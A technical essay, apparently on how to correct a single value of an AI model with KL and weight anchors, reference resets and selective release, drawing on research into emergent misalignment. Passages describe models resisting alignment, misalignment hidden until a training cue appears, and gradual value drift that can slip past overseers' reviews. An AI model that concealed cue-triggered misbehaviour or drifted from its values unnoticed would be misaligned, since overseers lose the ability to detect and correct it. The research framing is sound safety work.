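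But *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, with errors rising during training. The penalty in that experiment, though, compared the model with the recent snapshot that had generated its training replies. Such a penalty steadies the updates but doesn't preserve old values.

Setting β to zero leaves some restraints on individual updates. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning on a model's own replies keeps each update close to the current policy, and that clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change a reply's probability, has a similar effect. But these restraints are always relative to the latest version of the model, so many small updates can still take the assistant a long way from its original values, though they give its overseers more chances to notice.

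### Elasticity, or resistance without a penalty

A model may resist some changes even when the objective doesn't penalise them. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity and divides it into two parts. Resistance is a model's tendency to keep the behaviour it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly to that behaviour when later training pushes it that way.

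Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a model as a compression program, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity does best overall by compressing its largest dataset well. Adding a small new dataset worsens the compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to the older dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as much. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, in which the largest dataset is the stiffest spring and stretches least.

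The theorem assumes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas fine-tuning usually uses only the new one. It also assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. The evidence for elasticity therefore comes mostly from their experiments.

To test resistance, they split a fine-tuning dataset into three parts, trained a model on each part in turn, and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on text written by later ones (forward alignment) and later copies on text written by earlier ones (inverse alignment). Training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets and three Llama models. With Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca dataset, the loss between the first two copies was 0.159 for inverse alignment and 0.202 for forward alignment.

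The gap between the forward and inverse losses was often small on the safety data, which is the closest of the three datasets to a value correction. In seven of nine comparisons, the forward loss was less than 6% higher than the inverse loss. The other two gaps, of about 20%, both came from Llama 3 8B. The two directions also used different target texts, so if the later copies wrote less predictable text, the forward loss would be higher even without resistance.

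The rebound experiments are closer to what a developer would see. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, such as safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models given more of the initial training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster once training on the opposing examples began. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour.

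The rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones' performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. More pretraining data had the same effect on TinyLlama, a small open model. All of these models are far smaller than current leading systems, and Ji and colleagues do not settle how elasticity changes with scale.

### Loosening a rule and tightening one carry different risks

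If elasticity is real, a correction should be easier to train when it moves the assistant towards its pretrained behaviour. The paramedic correction probably does this, because people wrote most of the pretraining text and people generally tell a paramedic what medication someone takes. But people also gossip about illness, so a few hundred examples of disclosure might also weaken the rule in ordinary conversation.

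Suppose the assistant had the opposite fault and shared health information too freely. Teaching it discretion would probably move it away from its pretrained behaviour, so the correction should take more data, and later training on unrelated tasks could gradually undo it. Without an anchor, then, loosening a rule mainly risks unintended changes to other behaviour, while tightening one risks a correction that doesn't last.

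Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found signs of rebound even in harmless training. They fine-tuned aligned models on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples, chosen by the size of each example's gradient. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate of harmful prompts rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% after training on examples with gradients near the median. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for the near-median examples) and further from its aligned version (0.25, against 0.17).

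The evidence that these examples specifically undo alignment is weaker. Bach and colleagues checked whether large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. They found modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers. Many large-gradient examples were questions with very short answers, unlike the model's usual long replies.

Their remedy is to leave large-gradient examples out of training. That may help against drift, but it would work poorly for a correction, because a demonstration of disclosure contains a reply that the assistant almost never gives. Such an example is likely to have a large gradient, so the filter would tend to remove it.

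Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, qualify the idea that models simply return to pretraining. They derive a formula for supervised fine-tuning in which the new data push the model one way and its current habits push back. Both effects are scaled by p(1 − p), the probability of an aligned reply times the probability of a misaligned one, which also slows the paramedic correction. These habits push back harder when the model's replies are concentrated on a few patterns, and the formula has no separate term for the pretrained distribution.

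Huang and colleagues found that models trained to be safe quickly lost that safety when retrained on unsafe replies, and that models trained to be broadly misaligned quickly recovered when retrained on benign data. They conclude that safety and misalignment are both unstable. However, they had started from pretrained models with only light instruction training, and both groups returned to roughly that starting point, as Ji and colleagues would also predict.

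A second experiment distinguishes better between the two accounts. Huang and colleagues made four versions of a safety dataset, ranging from one fixed refusal template to replies in many styles. Models trained on the narrower versions lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety and even when the later training data was unrelated to safety. The amount of pretraining data can't explain that difference. A developer who wants the paramedic correction to last should therefore vary the wording and circumstances of the examples instead of repeating one script.

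They also found that a reversed value leaves a trace. They trained models on one behaviour, trained them away from it until their scores were back near the baseline, and then reintroduced the original data. The longer the first round of training had lasted, the faster the behaviour returned. The tests used only supervised training, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. If the result carries over, an assistant that passes every emergency test could still go back to refusing paramedics after a few batches of old refusal data.

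## Re-centering the anchor on the corrected system

Removing the anchor leaves the assistant's other values unprotected, and restoring the old anchor afterwards undoes the correction. Re-centering is meant to avoid both problems. The trainer keeps the penalty but replaces the anchor point with a newer version of the system, so the penalty starts again from zero and discourages departures from the assistant's current behavior.

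### Three ways to move the reference policy

The simplest method is a hard reset. The trainer runs anchored training for a while, copies the current model into the reference policy, and continues with the same β. Immediately after the copy, the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) also restarts the optimiser, which discards the running averages of past gradients used to scale each step.

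A soft update moves the reference policy a little at every step. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, replace each reference weight with

α × current weight + (1 − α) × old reference weight

where α lies between 0 and 1. If the model moves at a steady pace, the reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps. At α = 0.01 that would be 99 steps, but the values they mostly used, 0.6 and 0.8, keep it less than one step behind. An anchor that follows the model like this limits how fast the model moves but not how far, because the reference catches up whenever the model slows down.

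The trainer can also set conditions for moving the reference. *ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoDPO, a method for models that write programs, which splits DPO training into phases. At the end of each phase, EvoDPO compares several saved copies of the model and picks the one with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for divergence from the current reference. That copy becomes the new reference only if it beats the current reference's score by a set margin on a random sample of recent prompts and its average divergence from that reference is no more than 0.002 per token. Otherwise, the old reference stays in place.

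### Five stages at β = 0.5 end where one run at β = 0.1 does

Suppose every stage trains all the way to its best policy. The first stage multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. After a hard reset, the second stage multiplies the result by the same factor again. After i stages, as Ackermann and colleagues derive, the policy is

πᵢ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( i × r(y)/β ) / Z = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / (β/i) ) / Z

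This is exactly the optimum of a single run with the original reference policy and a penalty strength of β/i. Each stage adds Δr/β to the log-odds.

In the paramedic example with β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1, each stage adds 2 nats. The last column is for the scoring mistake that gives a reward of 0.3 for telling an employer about a user's illness.

| Stage | Equivalent β in a single run | Log-odds of disclosing to a paramedic | Paramedic disclosure rate | Employer disclosure rate |
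|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −4.9 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −2.9 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.167 | −0.9 | 0.29 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.957 | 0.020 |

One stage at β = 0.5 could never pass 0.7%, however long it ran. Five stages, with four resets between them, reach 95.7%.

Resets don't speed up the slow start of reinforcement learning. In the two-behaviour model, if each stage runs until it has covered 95% of its 2 nats, reaching a rate of 90% takes about 75% more steps than a single run at β = 0.1. The first stage accounts for more than 80% of those steps. Resetting earlier saves time but weakens the anchor, and resetting after every step would be the same as having no anchor.

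A single run at β = 0.1 has the same optimum, so in theory the main advantage of resets is their effect on later training. A final reset makes the corrected assistant the anchor. If later training no longer rewards disclosure, the original anchor would pull the disclosure rate back down, whereas the new one holds it at 95.7%. Even if someone mistakenly gives refusals a reward of 1, a stage at β = 0.5 can lower the rate only to 75%.

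### Resets often beat every fixed penalty strength

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, resetting the reference policy every 200 steps. They used a large reward model as a substitute for the true judge. It labelled the pairs that trained a smaller reward model, which supplied the rewards during training. The large model then graded the results, so they could check whether its scores rose along with the training reward. The table shows how often the large model preferred a model's summary to a reference summary.

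| Model | Supervised only | DPO | DPO with a moving reference | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The smaller Pythia model trained with resets did better than the larger one trained with a fixed reference. On Pythia 1B, none of the six fixed values of β tested, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the resets. The falling β described earlier did not match them either, even though each of its steps has the same ideal optimum as the corresponding reset stage.

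But the largest Qwen model gained nothing, and results on a broader set of instructions were mixed. Resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a fixed reference on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 27.1% against 27.6% on the 1.5-billion model, and 49.2% against 52.8% on the 3-billion model. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure three times for the 1.5-billion model, resets scored higher only once, by 42.4% to 38.5%, in the run with the most accurate reward model. Someone correcting a value with an unreliable judge may therefore not see the gains from the Reddit experiment.

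Resets have also helped in much longer training. *Scaling Up RL* reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following over eight successive runs, about 16,000 GPU-hours in all. The researchers reset the reference when validation scores stopped improving or fell. Extending the first run caused a sharp drop on programming problems, whereas a reset followed by training with the same settings kept validation scores rising. Later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of sampled replies or the length limit, so their gains are weak evidence about the effect of resets.

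Liu, Diao and colleagues explain that the KL term comes to dominate the loss as the model moves away from its reference. But their β was only 0.0001, so a reward gap of 1 would allow a shift of 10,000 nats. The old anchor was therefore probably not the main obstacle, even with divergence adding up over replies thousands of tokens long. Some of the benefit may have come from restarting the optimiser.

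For preference training, the evidence conflicts. On a Llama 3 8B base model, TR-DPO, the version by Gorbatovski and colleagues, raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from ordinary DPO's 18.2 to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. On the instruction-tuned version, the score rose from 40.3 to 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with hard ones. The DPO scores came from an earlier paper with the same set-up, so small differences between the experiments could account for part of the gain. In direct comparisons on three sizes of Pythia and two tasks, GPT-4 preferred hard updates to ordinary DPO in five of six cases, and soft updates in three. Ackermann and colleagues found almost no difference between the two DPO columns in the table above.

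### Why equal optima gave unequal results

Ackermann and colleagues tested the β/i rule by comparing a fixed β of 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. The rule predicts that the two will match after five stages, or 1,000 steps. At 1,200 steps the reward from the smaller reward model was about the same, but the reward from the large one was much higher with resets. Since the two policies differed in true reward, at least one of the runs had not reached the shared optimum. The rule describes where training would end for a perfectly flexible model with unlimited time. A real network follows a particular path through training and may settle on one of many policies with nearly the same training reward.

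Their explanation is that resets steer training towards policies whose reward is less sensitive to small changes in the weights. In a Pythia 1B run, the gradient jumped after each reset, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the model's current replies, so the next stage began in a region where the training reward was more reliable. Longer stages also did better, as this explanation predicts, although stages of 400 steps took too much compute to use routinely. A trainer who resets as soon as the reward flattens would miss most of the effect. The explanation also fits the poor results from a falling β, which never ties the model to the good region it has just found.

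In DPO, a reset makes the margins of the model and the reference policy equal again, so the weight of every training pair returns to one half. For the paramedic pair at β = 0.5, a reset at 50% disclosure raises the faded weight about sixteenfold. Gorbatovski and colleagues make a related argument. The loss flattens as training proceeds, and they suspect that this traps a model that has begun to move probability away from both replies in the pair and towards unrelated text.

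They also found that lowering β did not work as well as moving the reference. GPT-4 rated replies from models with a moving reference higher than replies from ordinary DPO models at the same divergence from the original model. But the moving-reference models got their best scores at larger divergences, which ordinary DPO could not reach without losing quality. That extra divergence is a drawback if the anchor was there to keep the model's other values near the original.

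### Moving the centre of a weight penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested that a trainer using EWC on several tasks in turn could keep a separate penalty for each, centred on the weights after that task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that this departs from the Bayesian reasoning behind EWC once there are more than two tasks.

After task A, the penalty has its centre at θ_A and a stiffness of λ_A F_A. The trainer learns task B with that penalty in place and arrives at θ_B. Since θ_B minimises the new loss plus the penalty, the slope of that sum is zero there. The parabola that best approximates the sum near θ_B therefore has its centre at θ_B, and its stiffness is the total from both tasks:

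½ Σ (λ_A F_A,ᵢ + λ_B F_B,ᵢ) (θᵢ − θ_B,ᵢ)²

For each further task, the trainer moves the centre to the latest weights and adds the new importance weights to a running sum. It can then discard the old centres, so storage stays the same however many tasks there are.

Keeping a penalty around θ_A as well would count the data from task A twice, because that penalty already influenced θ_B. This can undo much of a correction. For example, if a single weight has an old value of 0, the corrective data favour 1, and the anchor is as stiff as the curvature of the corrective loss, the weight settles at 0.5. With one penalty centred on 0.5, it stays there during later training that doesn't involve it. With equally stiff penalties centred on 0 and 0.5, it moves back to 0.25 and loses half of the correction. Huszár notes that tuning λ separately for each task can partly offset this bias, so trainers who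 do this may never see it in their experiments.

If the trainer repeats the corrective training from each new centre and adds to the stiffness each time, the weight moves to 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. After i stages it is where a single run with λ/i would have put it, which parallels the β/i rule. If the trainer moves the centre but keeps the original stiffness, the remaining gap halves at every stage. Under the earlier assumption that log-odds rise in proportion to the weight, the disclosure rate for the paramedic after five stages is 66% with the growing stiffness and 87% with the constant one. Neither method overshoots the 90% that best fits the data, whereas resets under a KL penalty keep raising the rate as long as the reward gap remains.

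### Whether to recompute the importance weights

Moving the anchor's centre does not update its stiffness. On emergency prompts, the Fisher information for the log-odds of disclosure was 0.001 when the assistant almost always refused, and it is 0.09 at a disclosure rate of 90%. A trainer who keeps the old figure gives the corrected behaviour about a ninetieth of the protection that a fresh calculation would, so later training could easily undo the correction. The trainer therefore needs to compute importance for the corrected behaviour at the corrected weights. Huszár's running sum includes this step, because it adds the importance from the newest data after each round.

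The contribution from the old data is harder to update. It estimates how sensitive the network was at its old weights, and becomes less accurate the further the correction has moved them. Huszár points out that a trainer who has kept the old data can refine the estimate, provided that each dataset has its own penalty. This seems worth the effort if the correction moved many weights a long way, but is probably unnecessary if it moved only a few.

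The old data will also contain emergencies in which the assistant refused. If the trainer recomputes importance from those recorded refusals, the result is 0.81 instead of 0.09, because the corrected assistant gives refusal a low probability. Importance has no direction, so this would not bring the refusals back. It would anchor disclosure nine times as stiffly as it should, making the next revision of the rule correspondingly harder. The trainer can avoid this by leaving those examples out or by sampling answers from the corrected assistant.

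### A reset keeps the drift along with the correction

The trainer copies the whole model into the anchor point, so the anchor then protects every change since the last reset, including unintended ones. After five stages at β = 0.5, the employer mistake has reached only 2%. If the trainer keeps resetting after the paramedic correction is complete, the mistake reaches 29% after ten stages and 89% after fifteen. A fixed anchor at β = 0.5 would have held it at 0.2% indefinitely.

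Limiting the size of each step does not limit the total change. The gate in *ATLAS* measures divergence from the current reference, not the original model. Small divergences grow with the square of the distance, so ten promotions in the same direction, each at the limit of 0.002 per token, can produce a divergence of about 0.2 per token from the original model, a hundred times the limit.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, prove a similar point about their own method. They first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and freeze the result. Then they start again from the original model and train it in rounds, each time towards a mixture of the current model and the frozen one. The divergence in each round is bounded, but if each round matches its target exactly, the model covers a fixed share of the remaining distance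 each time and converges on the frozen model. At their usual setting, an equal mixture and five rounds, it covers 97% of the distance in log-odds.

Taking small steps may still lead to a better endpoint, because real training doesn't match its targets exactly. On synthetic school mathematics, across three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the method matched the accuracy of fine-tuning at a low learning rate and kept more general ability. The models still lost 7% to 13% of their original general scores. On a medical calculation task, some schedules kept damaging general ability after task accuracy had levelled off. A trainer who watched only the paramedic disclosure rate could miss that kind of damage and then re-center the anchor on the damaged model.

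### Resets on a schedule, resets after review, and a second anchor

Scheduled resets, like those Ackermann and colleagues made every 200 steps, require no judgement about what has changed. *Scaling Up RL* bases its resets on performance, but a plateau may mean either that the anchor is blocking a wanted correction or that it is restraining a wrongly rewarded behaviour, as intended. When validation scores have fallen, an earlier snapshot may be a safer anchor than the current model.

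An automatic gate catches some of this. In one *ATLAS* task, the model wrote training objectives for a network that solves a physics equation. The gate rejected one candidate that reduced the error in the equation but greatly increased the error in the starting conditions. Acceptance rates ranged from 67.5% on a decision-making task to 4.0% on planning short routes between cities.

It is unclear how much the gate contributed to the results, because no experiment tested it alone. Moving the reference without a gate beat a fixed reference on three of four tasks. The full system did better on all four, but it added helper language models as well as the gate. The gate also uses the same evaluators that label the training pairs, so it can't catch the evaluators' mistakes. If the scoring procedure favors telling employers about illnesses, a model that tells them will pass. Jeon and colleagues advise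 against using their system in safety-critical settings without human review.

In a review, people decide whether to accept the changes before they become part of the new anchor. They can also set the number of resets in advance. The paramedic correction needs 9.1 nats at 2 nats per stage, so its overseers could authorise at most five stages.

The reviewers should compare each candidate with the original model as well as with the latest reference. If they use only the latest reference, they could approve a long series of changes that each look like noise. In a single stage, the employer mistake rises from 0.10% to 0.18%. They would need roughly 33,000 sampled replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting the cumulative rise to 2% after five stages would take only about 500 replies from each.

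A trainer can also keep the original model in the objective as a second, weaker anchor. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from two models is a geometric mixture of them, which means that its log-odds are a weighted average of theirs. Two KL penalties therefore act like one penalty with their combined strength and a reference policy somewhere between the two. If the trainer resets one anchor after every stage and never moves the other, repeated stages approach a total shift of

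Δr / β_original

and can't exceed it, however many resets there are. The strength of the moving anchor affects only how many stages it takes to get close.

Suppose the moving anchor has a strength of 0.4 and the original one 0.1. The limit for disclosure to paramedics is then 10 nats, which is enough for the correction, although reaching 90% takes eleven stages instead of five. The limit for the employer mistake is 3 nats, so the mistake never rises above 2%. The same idea works for weight penalties. Keeping an old centre would be double counting in Huszár's derivation, but a trainer can use it as a deliberate restraint by giving it a small λ.

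The drawback is that the original anchor still pulls the model toward refusing paramedics. The reward outweighs this pull as long as training rewards disclosure. If later training still includes emergencies but gives no reward on them, each stage with a reset undoes a fifth of the correction, and the disclosure rate falls from 90% to 59% after one stage and 25% after two. To prevent this, the trainer must either keep rewarding disclosure or remove the original anchor from emergencies while keeping it on everything else.

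## Releasing one value while the rest stay anchored

If the trainer lifts the anchor from emergencies alone, the paramedic correction can last without leaving the assistant's other values unprotected. This is easier with a KL penalty, which is measured on replies to particular prompts, so the trainer can leave out the emergency prompts. It is harder with a quadratic penalty, which acts on the model's weights, because once the trainer has added up the importance weights, the formula no longer shows which value each part came from.

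### Taking a merged weight penalty apart

Suppose the assistant first learned to keep financial records private and then learned the health rule. The first stage left a penalty of stiffness 4 centred at 0 on one of its weights. The health data favoured a value of 1.3 with a stiffness of 9, so the weight settled at (4 × 0 + 9 × 1.3)/13, or 0.9. A trainer who keeps a single merged penalty now stores only a stiffness of 13 and a centre of 0.9. Many pairs of penalties would give the same two numbers, so the trainer can't recover the health rule's share from them.

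Huszár also derives a version that keeps the shares apart. For each weight, the merged penalty equals a sum of separate penalties, one per dataset, plus a constant:

½ Σₜ λₜFₜ (θ − cₜ)²

Here cₜ is an adjusted centre for dataset t. If training on the latest dataset T leaves the weight at θ_T, then

c_T = ( total stiffness × θ_T − Σ λₜFₜcₜ ) / (λ_T F_T)

where the total includes dataset T and the sum covers only the earlier datasets. (Both formulas omit a term for weight decay. Huszár's printed version also lacks the λ_T in the denominator, but the two sides match only with it.) For the health rule, the centre is (13 × 0.9 − 4 × 0)/9, or 1.3. That is the value the health data favoured before the older penalty held the weight back.

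The trainer can now drop the health penalty, which leaves the financial one with a stiffness of 4 and its centre at 0. Subtracting 9 from the merged stiffness but leaving the centre at 0.9 would be a mistake, because the remaining penalty would preserve a shift that the health rule caused.

To use this method, the trainer must have kept the importance weights and the adjusted centre for every dataset. This takes two numbers per model weight for each dataset, while the merged version takes two per model weight in total. A trainer who kept only the latest running sum would have to recompute the health rule's importance from its old data, and would also need the running sum from that stage and the models saved before and after it. Without those records, the trainer can't separate the health rule from the rest.

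Each dataset has one penalty, so if the developer taught health and financial privacy from one collection of examples, the same penalty covers both. Even if health has its own penalty, dropping it releases the whole health rule, including the part that keeps a diagnosis from an employer. Huszár wanted to let a trainer revisit old data by dropping its penalty and training on it again as if for the first time, which suits a correction well. The trainer could change the answers for emergencies in the old health data, drop the penalty and retrain on the edited set, so that the ordinary examples teach the ordinary rule again. But this requires the old data, which the developer may no longer have.

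### When two values share a weight

Giving each value its own penalty helps little if the values depend on the same weights. Suppose a weight has a stiffness of 9 from the health rule and 4 from financial privacy, with both penalties centred on its current value, 0. The loss on the corrective data is lowest at 1 and has a curvature h of 1. With both penalties, the weight moves 1/(1 + 9 + 4), or about 7%, of the way to 1. Without the health penalty, it still moves only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the way.

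The trainer can push further by multiplying the corrective loss, but this makes financial privacy worse. Getting halfway takes a factor of 4, and getting 90% of the way takes a factor of 36. The remaining penalty, which estimates how much worse the network fits the financial data, rises from 0.08 at 20% of the way to 0.5 at halfway and 1.62 at 90%. Huszár notes that separate penalties can serve as running estimates of performance on each old task, so the trainer can at least track this damage.

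The correction works much better if another weight can also change the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour depends on the sum of this weight and a second one, which has a stiffness of 9 from the health rule but only 0.04 from financial privacy. With all the penalties in place, the sum moves 16% of the way to its target. Without the health penalties, it moves 96% of the way, almost entirely through the second weight.

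It is unclear how many such weights real networks have, though the exposure ratios of 0.91 to 0.96 that Ning and colleagues measured suggest few. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that the answer depends on the part of the network. In models that handle both images and text, it compared the importance weights for recalling facts about a person with those for describing what a picture shows, such as hair colour. The two overlapped most in the parts that process the image and pass it to the language model, and least in the language model's MLPs, the layers that transform each token's representation separately. A trainer could measure this overlap for two values and confine the correction to the layers where it is smallest.

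Even a successful release changes the importance weights of the values that stay anchored. *AIM* (2026) removed knowledge from a similar kind of model while a Fisher-weighted constraint protected the rest. It then measured the cosine similarity between the importance weights before and after, where 1 means no change in their pattern. The similarity was 0.61 to 0.66 for the removed knowledge and 0.67 to 0.79 for the protected knowledge. *AIM* calls the change for protected knowledge modest, but it is not much smaller than the change for removed knowledge. This is another reason to recompute importance weights after a correction.

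### Releasing a KL penalty prompt by prompt

With a KL penalty, the trainer can give each prompt its own penalty strength, β. In the paramedic example, β could be 0 for emergencies and 0.5 for everything else. The best policy under a KL penalty has a separate formula for each prompt, so in theory the two settings don't interfere. The last column below again assumes the scoring procedure mistakenly gives a reward of 0.3 for telling an employer about an illness.

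| Anchor | Disclosure to paramedics | Disclosure to employers |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 95.7% | 2% |
| β = 0 in emergencies, 0.5 elsewhere | rises towards 100% | 0.2% |

The training run has to include ordinary conversations, or the penalty won't act on them. They don't need scores or written answers, because the penalty only compares the model's probabilities with those of the reference policy.

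In a real network, the same weights shape the replies to both kinds of prompt. Suppose the network can't tell emergencies from ordinary conversations, and the training run contains equal numbers of each and rewards disclosure only in emergencies. The penalty on the ordinary prompts then holds disclosure at 0.7% on both kinds, the same as if the trainer had released nothing. The release works only to the extent that the network learns to distinguish the two, so the most useful ordinary prompts are those that resemble emergencies, such as an employer asking about a hospital stay.

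HyPO also lifts the anchor selectively, but it does so wherever the data contradict the reference policy, whereas here the overseers choose the prompts. They could also choose individual tokens within a reply. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) limits the KL penalty to tokens that matter for safety and lets the rest of the reply change during fine-tuning. A correction could do the reverse, lifting the penalty only from the few tokens that decide whether the assistant answers the paramedic. The penalty on the rest of the reply would still guard against repeated or garbled text.

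Anchoring a network's outputs may also protect unrelated abilities better than anchoring its weights. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a model on product photos and tested it on pictures of food, which it had not seen in training. A weight penalty did not preserve the food results at any strength that still let the model learn. A strong penalty on changes to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces to represent images, kept the food results almost unchanged.

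### A narrow change is harder to learn than a broad one

Soligo and colleagues tested this kind of release in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They taught a model a narrow bad behaviour and added a KL penalty on unrelated data, so that the penalty resisted the spread of the behaviour but not the learning of it. The penalty kept the change narrow, but the narrow solution needed a larger change to the weights than the broad one and was less stable. Kaczér and colleagues, who describe the result, call the defence fragile because the misalignment spread after minimal further training without the penalty.

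A toy version of the paramedic correction shows how this can happen. Suppose every question about a user's health activates a shared feature at strength 1, and emergencies also activate a feature of their own at strength 0.3. Each feature has one weight, and the log-odds of disclosure depend on each feature's strength multiplied by its weight. Gradient descent on emergencies alone changes each weight in proportion to its feature's strength, so the shared feature's weight changes more. By the time disclosure in emergencies reaches 90%, disclosure in ordinary health conversations has reached 81%.

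A strict penalty on the ordinary conversations holds the shared weight still, so the emergency weight has to produce the whole change. The weights have to move 3.5 times as far in total, and training takes about twelve times as many steps. If the trainer removes the penalty when the emergency rate reaches 90% and continues training on emergencies, the shared weight starts to move again. By the time the emergency rate reaches 99.9%, the ordinary rate has risen from 0.1% to 7%. The penalty on other prompts therefore has to stay in place until the corrective training ends.

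Adjusting the learning rate does not seem to be enough to keep a change narrow. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Among runs that had learned the advice equally well, none was clearly better aligned on general questions. They also found that if a test prompt's internal representation overlapped with those of the training prompts before training, it tended to shift in the same direction as theirs. A developer might use that overlap to predict which ordinary conversations most need the penalty.

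Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the same prompts that taught the bad medical advice, so it limited learning of the advice itself as well as its spread to other behavior. They compared this with mixing 5% ordinary examples into the training data. Like Soligo and colleagues' penalty, that method acts on prompts other than the ones that taught the advice.

| Training on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
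|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty on the training prompts | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| Ordinary examples chosen at random | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| Ordinary examples chosen by loss gap | 1.48% | 52.35% |

For the last row, they trained models to be misaligned in other fields and picked ordinary examples that those models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. They left out refusals, which had made the answers less coherent. This method kept the whole lesson and almost none of the spread. However, each figure comes from a single run, and about 11% of the general answers were incoherent, compared with 0.5% under the KL penalty. For the paramedic correction, a developer could train a copy of the assistant to tell everyone everything, then choose the conversations that the copy predicts worst relative to the original assistant.

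But a change can look narrower than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing benign data with misaligned data sometimes hid the misalignment instead of removing it. The models behaved well in ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the misaligned training data. The paramedic correction is supposed to depend on a cue, but the assistant might learn the wrong one, such as the word "ambulance". Tests of the correction should therefore include prompts from employers who mention ambulances.

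### Whether good corrections spread too

Soligo and colleagues taught the model something bad, and researchers still dispute why it spread. The toy example above works the same way whether the lesson is good or bad, because a shared change is easier to learn than a separate one.

Good lessons spread beyond the area in which they are taught. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful, which gave harmful replies to more than 90% of the test prompts. They then fine-tuned it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples, with the safety examples all from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the worst of the eight resulting models gave harmful replies about 56 percentage points less often on a test covering many categories. This result may exaggerate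 how far good values spread, because a model that had only learned to refuse more often would also have done well on that test.

Models also generalize from the reasons given in the examples. Del Pinal and colleagues had a larger model write the safety examples according to one of four ethical outlooks. Models trained on the consequentialist examples, for instance, became more likely to agree with utilitarian statements. If the paramedic demonstrations explained that good outcomes justify breaking rules, the assistant might start to apply that reasoning to its other rules. Presenting emergencies as an exception within the health rule seems safer, although the study did not test this.

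*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found less spread, with consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, though larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early often avoided it. In the medical experiments, early stopping prevented a spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases, but it was harder to separate learning the task from the spread when the training topic was close to the one being tested. That is a bad sign for the paramedic correction, because telling a paramedic and telling an employer are closely related.

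*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to details as minor as reply length. Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a few good examples, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers equalised the lengths. A trainer correcting the assistant should therefore keep disclosures and refusals similar in length, so that the results reflect their content.

A good correction probably spreads differently from bad advice. Harmful medical advice conflicts with most of what an aligned model has learned, so a general shift in character is an easy way for the model to fit it. But telling a paramedic about a user's medication fits the assistant's existing concern for the user, so the main risk is probably that the correction will spread to neighbouring cases, such as telling relatives or employers, rather than to unrelated topics.

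### Unlearning one thing with importance weights

Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest, and several of their methods use importance weights. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, used EWC to make image generators forget a concept. Their penalty covered everything the model had learned, including the unwanted concept, so they trained against that part of the anchor instead of releasing it.

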